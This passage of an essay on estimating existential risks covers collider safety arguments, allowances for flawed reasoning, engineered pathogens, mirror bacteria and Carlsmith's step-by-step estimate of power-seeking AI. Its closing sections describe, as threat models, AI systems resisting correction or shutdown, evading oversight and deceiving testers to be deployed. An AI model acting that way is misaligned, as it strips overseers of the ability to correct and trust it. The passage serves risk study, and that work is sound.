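The comparison is inexact, however, because debris from a cosmic ray hitting the Moon keeps moving fast and has little chance to react with anything, while two beams meeting head-on can leave slow debris, which is more dangerous. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz addressed this in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Magnetic fields in the galaxy would slow any strangelets produced, and newly forming stars would absorb them. The observed number of supernovae limits how often strangelets could destroy stars. From this limit, the three calculated that the chance of a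 catastrophe at RHIC was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over its planned ten years.

#### Kent's criticism

Kent points out that this figure is an upper bound. The true risk could be zero, and according to current theory it is. But the bound alone is reassuring only if people would accept a risk that high. With 6 billion people alive, a 2 × 10⁻⁸ chance of killing everyone means an expected 120 deaths. Kent thought no government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people. A second group of physicists, Busza and colleagues, used the Moon's survival to calculate a bound of 10⁻⁵ under their most cautious assumptions, or 60,000 expected deaths.

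Some of the claims made for the bounds were wrong. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but at a risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be 63 per cent. In a note added in 2015, Kent observed that if the risk were exactly at Busza and colleagues' bounds, the Moon would have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving. This is a much weaker standard of proof than the survival chances of one in ten or one in a million used to bound the risk of natural extinction. At the usual 95 per cent standard, Busza and colleagues' bounds would be three times as high.

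After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues withdrew the claim that their bounds were reassuring enough, and relied on the theoretical arguments instead. Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the original version in April 2003.

Officials also discussed an "asteroid test", under which an experiment is acceptable if its extinction risk is lower than the risk from asteroids, about 10⁻⁹ per year. Kent objected that an unavoidable natural risk doesn't justify adding an avoidable one. He compared the collider bounds with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow at most about a one-in-a-million chance per year of an accident that kills a handful of people. Applying the same standard to the whole world population would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ per year.

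#### Several arguments instead of one

The safety case for the LHC was better because Giddings and Mangano (2008) gave three arguments about black holes, each of which would still matter if the previous one failed.

1. Several physical theories imply that any black hole made at the LHC would evaporate almost at once.
2. If black holes didn't evaporate, cosmic rays would have made them too, and the Earth would have trapped them long ago unless they could lose their electric charge. A black hole that doesn't evaporate probably couldn't do that.
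3. If black holes were stable and had no charge, those that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see. The others would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime.

The paper found no significant risk but didn't give a number. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), however, reports that Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford.

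### The chance that the argument is wrong

Nobody's reasoning is reliable enough to support a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ by itself. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why. Let X be the catastrophe, and let A mean that the argument for safety is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the total probability of the catastrophe is

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

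The chance that two things are both true is the chance of the second multiplied by the chance of the first given the second. This gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose that this probability is one in a billion, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 1,000 if it were. The possibility that the argument is sound then adds just under one in a billion to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

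#### How often are arguments wrong?

Ord and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake. A theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. A model can leave something out, even if the theory is right. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb ignored the contribution of lithium-7 and predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The bomb produced 15, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Finally, a calculation can contain an error. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another required metric ones.

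One study of biomedical papers estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 would be retracted if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals. The rate may be lower in physics, but papers can also contain serious errors without being retracted. Dar and colleagues' argument about RHIC had about 30 steps. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of at least one mistake. The risk from such mistakes would then exceed the calculated bound of 2 × 10⁻⁹ unless the chance of catastrophe given a mistake were below about one in 1.5 million.

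In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the RHIC safety argument ignored the observation selection effect. Their corrected limit, 10⁻¹² per year, was lower than the original one. An experiment can be safe even when the argument for its safety is wrong, so the formula needs P(X|not A) as well as P(not A).

That number is also the hardest to estimate. It is roughly the risk we would assign if we had never seen the argument. Ord and colleagues suppose, for illustration, that the LHC would be acceptable if it caused no more than 1,000 expected deaths. If there were a 1 in 10,000 chance that the safety case was flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it overly bold to assume this without a separate argument. But the feared disasters also required several unlikely claims about physics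 to be true, which is some reason for a low number even without the safety report. The formula shows that an extremely low estimate needs more support, but this doesn't mean the true risk is high.

#### Does this inflate every risk?

An allowance for error raises an estimate substantially only when the calculated risk is very low. An adjustment that doubles a risk of 0.001 per cent would raise a risk of 10 per cent to only 10.001 per cent. The allowance can also lower a very high estimate. If an argument implies a 90 per cent chance of disaster, but has a 50 per cent chance of being flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent if it were flawed, the overall risk falls to 45.5 per cent.

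Nobody can prove that an everyday action, such as dropping a pencil, won't destroy the world. But nobody can suggest how it would, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Colliders and atomic bombs were different because physicists could describe a specific mechanism for disaster. A similar worry is Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands action by claiming a tiny probability of enormous harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on assessing risks in public, argues that this worry has little relevance to AI because the probabilities that people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

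Using independent arguments also reduces the allowance for error. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. This holds only if the arguments are independent. Kent warned that the bounds for RHIC rested partly on theory, so a mistake in the theory could undermine the bounds too. In an earlier paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, he recommended giving one group the job of finding flaws in the safety case. Ord and colleagues likewise suggest that a "red" team and a "blue" team should criticise each other's work.

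Estimates of natural risk should also allow for the chance that the argument behind them is wrong. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the argument from long survival is badly flawed, and the risk would be 1 per cent if so, Ord's estimate of 1 in 10,000 for the century roughly doubles to 1 in 5,000. That is still well below his estimate of 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war alone.

### Estimating without frequencies

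Researchers have used many other methods to estimate existential risks. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviewed 67 estimates and rated ten methods. It rated each method on how well it used the evidence (rigour), how well it handled uncertainty, how easily small research groups could use it (accessibility), and how useful its results were (utility). The last column below is about a hazard that has never happened.

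| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility | Usable without frequencies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low | Only as a starting point |
| Extrapolation and simple models | Low | Low | High | Low | Only if smaller events or individual steps have a record |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Yes, with judged inputs |
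| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium | Yes, with judged inputs |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High | For parts of the problem |
| Individual opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low | Yes |
| Opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Weighted opinions | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low | Yes, but the weights are hard to justify |
| Structured expert judgement | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Yes |
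| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Mainly for lesser events |

The best-known analytical argument is the doomsday argument, which is based on our place in human history. We are unlikely to be among the first 5 per cent of all the people who will ever live, so there is probably a limit on how many are still to come. Estimates differ widely between versions of the argument, from a chance of extinction below 2.5 per cent within 5,100 years to a 20 per cent chance within a century.

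Estimates from simple models can differ just as widely. Two groups used the same model to estimate the risk that research on modified influenza would cause a pandemic. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that containment fails, but their results differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

Even so, decomposition is one of the better options, because critics can dispute each step separately. Each probability must be conditional on the earlier steps. Kent thought that if the first three conditions for a strangelet disaster were true, the last two would be plausible. With invented figures of 1 per cent for each of the first three and 50 per cent for each of the last two, the product is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. Using 1 per cent for all five would give 10⁻¹⁰, which is 2,500 times too low. Bayesian networks handle such connections better than fault trees, because they record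 how the probability of each event depends on the others. When evidence is scarce, though, the results still depend heavily on the initial probabilities.

Those inputs usually have to come from experts. According to Beard and colleagues, 45 per cent of the sources they reviewed relied at least partly on opinion, including every source on AI. Engineers face the same problem with more familiar risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* notes that those who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* could not draw on large statistical trials either.

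Structured expert judgement tries to improve those opinions, though it may not make them accurate. In the Delphi technique, experts answer a question, read an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Manheim instead asked infectious-disease experts whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. Many at first rejected the idea. He asked them to name a fundamental reason why it was impossible, and then to describe the properties such a disease would need. Only one expert still called it impossible, citing confidence in public health responses, not anything about diseases.

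Baum replied to the review in the same year. In his summary for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), he observes that the methods with the best results are also the hardest to use. He adds that a probability matters only if it affects a decision, so people should take a precaution that reduces a risk and has no downside, whatever the size of the risk. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accept that there is a trade-off between good results and ease of use but argue that researchers could easily improve both.

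Baum is right that many decisions don't require a number, but the dominance claim is about shares of a total, so testing it requires at least rough numbers. Beard and colleagues recommend following the IPCC, which reports how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are. Someone could then estimate a 5 per cent risk for AI and a 0.1 per cent risk for nuclear war while having much less confidence in the first figure.

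## Estimating the risk from engineered pathogens

Estimates of the chance that an engineered pathogen will cause an existential catastrophe this century range from about one in 600,000 to Ord's one in 30. They draw on biology, the record of smaller attacks and accidents, and judgement. They depend heavily on how likely it is that a pandemic severe enough to kill hundreds of millions of people would kill everyone.

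### What design could change

Natural diseases have caused the largest death tolls in history. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, report that the 1918 influenza killed more than 50 million people and that smallpox killed perhaps ten times as many in the twentieth century. But natural selection doesn't favour a disease that kills everyone, because a pathogen that kills its host quickly has less time to reach the next one. The variants that spread best are therefore often not the deadliest. Biologists call this the trade-off between virulence and transmission. It is only a tendency, and HIV is largely an exception because people can pass it on for years before it kills them.

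Natural selection favours the variants that leave the most descendants, but a designer could aim for a combination of traits that selection would rarely produce. The evidence that this is possible is indirect. Each of the worst traits already exists in some disease, though no known disease has all of them. Untreated rabies kills nearly everyone who falls ill with it, the 1918 influenza reached almost every community on Earth, and chickenpox can infect over 95 per cent of a population. Researchers have published experiments in which altered viruses became more contagious, more lethal or harder to treat, and the Soviet weapons programme made similar changes.

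These results show that people can alter single traits, but not that anyone can combine all the worst ones in one agent that spreads among humans. Selection would also resume as soon as the agent was released, and milder variants might then outcompete the original.

Disease has driven some species extinct, mostly amphibians but also a rat on Christmas Island. Some human populations have come close. After Europeans brought several new diseases to North America at once, the Massachusett lost 86 per cent of their people and the Western Abenaki 98 per cent. If a disease killed 98 per cent of the people alive today, it would be by far the worst catastrophe in history but not extinction, because about 160 million people would survive, more than the population of Russia.

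### The steps from a laboratory to extinction

Decomposition works for pathogens much as it did for Hellman's crisis over Cuba. One way to divide up the route is

annual rate of existential catastrophe = r × w × l × s × f × e

- r is the number of serious attempts or risky projects per year.
- w is the chance that one of them produces a working agent.
- l is the chance that the agent gets out, on purpose or by accident.
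- s is the chance that it then spreads around the world.
- f is the chance that the response fails and the outbreak becomes a global catastrophe, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie loosely define as 100 million deaths.
- e is the chance that humanity never recovers from such a catastrophe, because everyone dies or civilisation collapses for good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is one serious attempt every ten years, that 5 per cent of attempts produce a working agent, and that half of those agents get out. Suppose also that 30 per cent of released agents spread worldwide and that the response fails in 20 per cent of those cases. The rate of global catastrophe is then 0.015 per cent per year, or about 1.5 per cent per century. If e, the chance that a global catastrophe becomes existential, is 1 in 1,000, the existential risk is 0.0015 per cent per century. If e is 1 in 10, the risk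 is 0.15 per cent, so two people who agree on the risk of a global catastrophe could still differ a hundredfold on existential risk.

Accidents and attacks need separate calculations. A laboratory accident requires no malice, and the laboratory already has the agent, so the first steps are easy and only the release is unlikely. But nobody chose that agent to defeat vaccines. An attacker has to succeed at every step, and most people who want to kill don't want to kill everyone. The rare attacker who does would try to make f and e as high as possible. An average e for all outbreaks would therefore be too high for accidents and too low for this kind of attack.

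### Three methods and their answers

Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the risk of extinction in three ways and warned that the results were rough guesses, useful mainly for comparing orders of magnitude.

| Method | Risk per year | Risk over a century | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert survey | About 0.02% | 2% (by 2100) | That the experts' impressions are accurate |
| Laboratory accidents and misuse | 0.0000016–0.00008% | 0.00016–0.008% | That 1 pandemic in 10,000 is existential |
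| Extrapolation from terrorism | 0.00014% | 0.014% | That the pattern in small attacks continues up to billions of deaths |
| Extrapolation from war | 0.00005% | 0.005% | The same, and that biological weapons cause a tenth of the worst wars |

#### The survey

In an informal survey at the 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, the median estimate of the chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2 per cent. The median for a natural pandemic was 0.05 per cent, one-fortieth as high.

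The survey asked directly about extinction, whereas researchers using the other methods have to infer the risk. However, the organisers didn't correct for who chose to answer or check how good the respondents were at estimating probabilities. The respondents also didn't have to explain how the pandemic would start or why the last survivors would die, so someone who doubts the median of 2 per cent can't dispute a specific step in the reasoning.

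#### The laboratory model

The second method starts from a 2015 report on research that makes pathogens more dangerous. In it, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the chance that an accident in such research in the United States would cause a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 per cent per year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this because Gryphon had judged deliberate misuse about as serious a risk as accidents. They then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the relevant research takes place in the United States. The result is 0.016 to 0.8 per cent per year, which implies a 1.6 to 55 per cent chance of at least one such pandemic in a century.

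These figures are alarming for a pandemic, but the resulting extinction risk is tiny because Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume that only 1 pandemic in 10,000 would be existential. They call this number "somewhat arbitrary" and meant it to be very cautious. The extinction estimate largely depends on it. If 1 pandemic in 100 were existential, the top of the range would be 0.8 per cent per century, not far below the survey's figure. The early steps are uncertain too, since estimates from the two groups that modelled influenza research differed by a factor of more than 10 million.

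The 1 in 10,000 estimate includes the permanent collapse of civilisation, although elsewhere in the paper "existential risk" means the death of everyone. If collapse is more likely than extinction, the chance of extinction alone is even lower.

#### The power law

The third method extends the record of past violence. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that an attack kills more than x people is

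P(more than x deaths) = x^(−α)

For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons, earlier research put α at about 0.5. At that value, an attack that kills more than 1,000 people is about 30 times rarer than one that kills a single person. The chance that an attack kills more than 5 billion people is (5 billion)^(−0.5), or 0.0014 per cent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack per year and a 10 per cent chance that an attack on that scale would cause human extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

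For wars, α is 0.41, and about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. Assuming a new war every two years, a 10 per cent chance that biological weapons caused the deaths, and a 10 per cent chance that extinction followed, the risk of extinction from biological warfare is about 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year.

These calculations are very sensitive to α. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 divides the estimate for terrorism by about nine, and lowering it to 0.4 multiplies the estimate by about nine. There is also no good reason to think that one formula holds from a handful of deaths to 5 billion. It gives a chance of about 1 in 300,000 that an attack kills more than 100 billion people, although only about 8 billion people are alive. The formula must fail above some number of deaths, but no attack has been large enough to show where. It could overestimate the risk of very large attacks, because an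 ordinary attack stops when the attacker runs out of weapons, or underestimate it, because a contagious disease can keep spreading by itself.

#### Why the answers differ

The survey's figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest laboratory estimate and about 140 times the estimate from terrorism. Part of the gap arises because the laboratory model and the power law assume that the coming century will resemble the recent past. According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, both methods therefore omit the main source of future risk, which is technology that puts advanced weapons within reach of far more people. The surveyed experts could take that into account, though nobody knows how they did so.

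Millett and Snyder-Beattie also cite Martin Rees's 50 per cent as a chance of extinction, but that was a forecast for civilisation.

### The case for a low estimate

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Exaggerating the risks part 13 Ord on biorisk* that the usual estimates are too high. He reports that many leading effective altruists (people in a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources) put the chance of a biological existential catastrophe by 2100 at 1 to 3.3 per cent, while many specialists in biosecurity and public health doubt that the risk is high. James Fodor makes a similar case in a critical review of *The Precipice*.

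Thorstad also says he has struggled to get effective altruists to tell him directly what the threat is. They have a legitimate reason to be vague, because a detailed scenario could help someone carry out an attack. But if the argument is kept secret, outsiders can't be persuaded by it or check it for mistakes.

The public record supports the sceptics. Gryphon Scientific's report listed 42 incidents of biological terrorism between 1972 and 2014, and only one, the 2001 anthrax letters in the United States, killed anyone. Five people died. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a more troubling case because it sought biological weapons to cause human extinction. It had plenty of money and members with scientific training, but its attempts to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin are not known to have killed anyone. Its deadly attacks used sarin, a chemical weapon.

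Governments did more damage, though nothing close to a global catastrophe. At least one state had an offensive biological weapons programme in most years of the last century. Historians have recorded 18 cases of actual or possible use between 1915 and 2000. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns during the Second World War caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one of them started an outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. There is no evidence that any state tried to build a weapon that could threaten humanity as a whole. A contagious weapon could spread back and kill the attacker's own population, which gives most governments a strong reason to avoid one.

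These failures are good evidence that the work was hard with the methods of the time, but weak evidence that it will stay hard. Aum also shows that the motive exists. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that governments could have an incentive to build such weapons as a deterrent if the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans them, broke down. A state might see a threat to destroy everyone as useful even if it never expected to carry it out.

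#### Many amateurs or a few large programmes

In 2020 Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson argued that cheaper biotechnology has multiplied the number of people who might cause harm, and that together these people could make up most of the danger even though each is a very small threat. Montague (2023) replied that creating a biological agent with very severe consequences would take a large research and development programme, which intelligence agencies could detect.

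An invented example shows what they disagree about. Suppose a project has ten difficult steps and a state has a 90 per cent chance of completing each one, which gives it about a 35 per cent chance of completing the project. Someone working alone, with a 20 per cent chance at each step, would succeed about once in 10 million attempts, so it would take about 3.4 million such people to match one state. If better tools raised the individual's chance to 40 per cent per step, about 3,300 people would be enough. Montague's conclusion is reasonable as long as the steps stay difficult for amateurs, but the comparison can change quickly if they all become easier at once.

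Much of the difficulty of engineering a pathogen lies in tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily get from written instructions. The need for this skill protects against amateurs far more than against trained scientists, because even a single expert who turned malicious would already have it.

#### Reaching the last survivors

To cause extinction, a disease would also have to reach islands, remote villages and ships at sea, and kill even people with genetic resistance. A disease that infected 95 per cent of humanity would miss about 400 million people. Many of them would close their borders or hide once the danger was obvious.

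The usual reply is that survivors might die later as food supplies and medicine failed, or that an attacker might use several diseases. These possibilities make e higher than an estimate based on the death rate alone. But people lived in small groups without modern medicine for nearly all of human history, so a collapse would not by itself make extinction likely. For an ordinary contagious disease, the evidence supports a much lower probability of extinction than of a global catastrophe.

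### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could weaken that conclusion. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), 38 scientists warned that such bacteria might do harm on a scale that no known disease could. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed DNA components instead.

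Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might respond weakly to mirror bacteria, whose molecules are reversed. Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it didn't clear mirror bacteria, they might multiply unchecked in many species, including people and crops. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, so these might persist in soil and water. New antibiotics couldn't protect whole ecosystems, and isolation would be a much weaker defence, because people in remote places could then be exposed repeatedly without meeting an infected traveller.

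Some of the 38 had once hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most started out sceptical that the danger was serious. They concluded that they could not rule out mirror bacteria causing lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. They said their analysis was uncertain and that the ability to create mirror life was probably at least a decade away. They did not estimate the probability of extinction, and their conclusion doesn't imply one.

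#### The scientific response

Zhu (2025), whose laboratory at Westlake University in China makes mirror-image molecules, thinks mirror organisms are much further off than the warning implies. His group took nearly four years to make one long piece of mirror protein, and a living cell would need hundreds to thousands of different components. Nobody has built even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. Zhu also suggests that the immune response might be stronger than expected, because some of the sugars on a cell's surface are less consistently one-handed than its proteins.

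Zhu would treat the first ordinary cell built from parts as a checkpoint, and he believes there would still be time for new rules after it. Adamala and colleagues want barriers in place well before then, because a method that worked with ordinary components might also work with mirror ones. They disagree mainly about timing and which research to restrict. Zhu also supports preventing the creation of organisms that could endanger people or the environment.

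Ecologists have also questioned whether mirror organisms could compete with natural ones. *Ecological constraints to mirror life* (2026), a preprint, models how they would compete for resources in existing ecosystems, and Chemistry World's *Would mirror life really threaten our own?* describes new modelling in which natural cells outcompete them in the wild. Mirror cells couldn't digest much of the food that ordinary bacteria eat. Adamala and colleagues had accepted this disadvantage, but they noted that many common bacteria can live on nutrients that have no handedness, and that freedom from predators might make up for a poorer diet. Even if mirror bacteria lost the competition for food in soil, they might still be able to infect an animal with no effective immune response. Only experiments could answer some of these questions, but Adamala and colleagues say that the useful experiments,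 such as testing how immune systems react to mirror molecules, don't require making a mirror organism.

#### Policy since the warning

Some of the scientists behind the warning argue in Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat* that the possible benefits of mirror bacteria don't outweigh the dangers. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board called for international guardrails well before mirror life becomes possible. Most proposals would not restrict research on individual mirror molecules, because these can't reproduce and might make long-lasting drugs. Attendees at a US workshop saw few risks in such molecules, according to the National Academies' summary, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* recommends global rules on creating mirror organisms and screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

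A hazard like this can add substantially to the total risk even if it is unlikely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 per cent chance that someone makes a robust mirror bacterium by 2100, a 50 per cent chance that it then escapes, a 10 per cent chance that it then spreads worldwide, and a 10 per cent chance that this kills everyone. Multiplying these gives a 0.05 per cent chance of extinction, more than three times the century figure extrapolated from terrorism. Nobody could have found this risk by studying past attacks. But each number could easily be ten times too high, and an effective ban would reduce the first one.

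### Help from AI

AI could make the early steps easier by teaching people the skills they lack. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research on this and found much of it speculative or methodologically weak. The review concluded that the AI models of the time posed no immediate risk.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest experiment so far, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus leading large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, with their safety filters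 switched off.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference easily explained by chance. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8 against 55.3 per cent) and tended to get further through the other tasks before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, but they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which fits the idea that laboratory skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading.

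Hong and colleagues planned their trial for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. So few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It is therefore decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't turn most novices into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they gave no help.

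The trial may also overstate or understate what novices could do with AI in a real attack. The participants' work was easier than a real attempt because they had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain any materials, did simplified versions of some tasks and never had to combine the tasks into one continuous project. But developers have since released more capable models, and users are getting better at working with them. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be an appropriate estimate of the worst case. They also tested only novices, so the trial doesn't measure how much AI would help a trained team. In *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, Mauroni quotes Hersman and Nelson's complaint that AI companies concentrate too much on lone terrorists making viruses and neglect states and organised groups.

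OpenAI and Anthropic use thresholds that reflect this difference. The lower threshold is help that would let people with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, and the higher one is help that would let experts develop a new or much more dangerous weapon. In 2025 both companies strengthened the safeguards on some new models because they couldn't rule out that the models had reached the lower threshold. A model that passed it would enable more people to attempt an attack, which would increase r and w and therefore the risk of a global catastrophe. It would increase e much less, since no known pathogen has the combination of traits needed to kill everyone. The help that AI could give to experts, which the trial didn't measure, matters more for the risk of extinction.

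## Estimating the risk from advanced artificial intelligence

The best-known attempt to estimate AI risk by breaking it into steps comes from Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI safety. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he multiplied the probabilities of six steps on one route to catastrophe and got about 5 per cent by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. Reviewers invited by Open Philanthropy gave estimates from 0.00002 per cent to over 77 per cent.

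The risk from AI is difficult to estimate partly because an AI system, unlike every other hazard in this comparison, may pursue goals, meaning that it uses a model of the world to plan and act toward an objective. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to stop anyone from cleaning it up. An AI system whose objective conflicted with what people wanted might try to stop them from correcting it or switching it off, because staying switched on and gaining resources would help it reach almost any objective. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence. If it is right, a safeguard that would contain a passive hazard might fail against AI, because the system could look for a way around the safeguard.

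AI may also speed up its own development. Unlike a virus, an AI system can write software and run experiments that lead to a more capable successor, so a record of safe operation could quickly become outdated.

People build AI for its benefits. Few people have use for a pathogen that could kill millions, but an AI system capable enough to be dangerous could also be extremely profitable. A developer who isn't sure the system is safe therefore has a reason to use it anyway, especially if a competitor might do so first.

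### Misuse, loss of control and gradual loss of influence

In a misuse catastrophe, people use AI to do harm on purpose, for instance to design a pathogen or attack a power grid. A pandemic caused with an AI system's help could count under either AI or engineered pathogens. Both are emerging technologies, so the choice doesn't affect the dominance claim as long as nobody counts the same catastrophe twice.

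Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, which could happen without anyone intending harm. According to Inside Privacy's summary, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, systems would have to be able to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down for this to happen.

People could also lose influence gradually, without any system seizing it. Firms and governments might hand over one decision after another because AI made each one faster or cheaper, and those who refused might lose out to competitors. Eventually people might be unable to change course. Liu and colleagues called slow disasters of this kind "boring apocalypses". This route is the hardest to quantify because there is no single event whose annual rate could be estimated, and people could disagree about whether it had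 already happened.

Carlsmith's estimate covers only loss of control to systems that seek power. It excludes cases in which AI gives the wrong people power or a system with a faulty objective causes a catastrophe without seeking power. The total risk from AI should therefore be higher than his figure of 5 per cent. If misuse and gradual loss of influence each added a 2 per cent risk, and the three risks were independent, the total would be about 8.8 per cent.

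### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith's argument is about systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also have a reasonably accurate picture of what they could achieve by gaining power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

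Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

| Step, by 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
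| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third step depends on how developers use machine learning to make these systems. They search for a system that scores well on some measurable test, but they don't directly choose or understand the objective it ends up with. A system might behave well during testing because that would get it deployed. But Carlsmith regards such deception as a fairly specific behaviour, and expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems in time. He therefore gives this step a probability below 50%.

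At the fourth step, he expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings, and he thinks companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. But many organisations might be able to use these systems, and some would be careless. The fifth step is much more extreme than the fourth, because a society could suffer a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six hurricanes like Katrina, and still regain control.

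Carlsmith considers the last step close to certain, but it is a judgement about values. Nearly everyone could lose power permanently without dying, so his 5 per cent estimate is not a probability of human extinction. It also covers only the years to 2070, whereas the dominance claim extends to 2100. Carlsmith notes that a later date would raise the figure.

#### Changing two steps

Steps 3 and 5 have the lowest probabilities, so they have the most room to rise. If we double both to 80 per cent and leave the others unchanged, the product rises from 5.1 to about 21 per cent. If we instead lower step 3 to 20 per cent and step 5 to 10 per cent, it falls to about 0.6 per cent. Two people could therefore agree on four of the six steps and still reach final estimates that differ by a factor of 32.

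Carlsmith ran a similar check. He got a total of about 1 per cent with low values for the steps and about 40 per cent with high ones, and he says his central estimate moves between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood. He also warns that most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. His figure of 5 per cent is best read as his judgement in 2021. The steps are more useful than the total, because other people can replace any number they disagree with.

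### Does a long chain understate the risk?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that multiplying the probabilities of successive steps gives answers that are much too low, because someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will tend to give each step a probability of about 50 per cent. Six such steps multiply to 1.6 per cent and three multiply to 12.5 per cent, so the answer depends mostly on how many steps the author chose. For his own estimate, Soares used a three-step version and multiplied 85, 95 and 95 per cent to get about 77 per cent. When he tried all six steps, he got 69 per cent, and he took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

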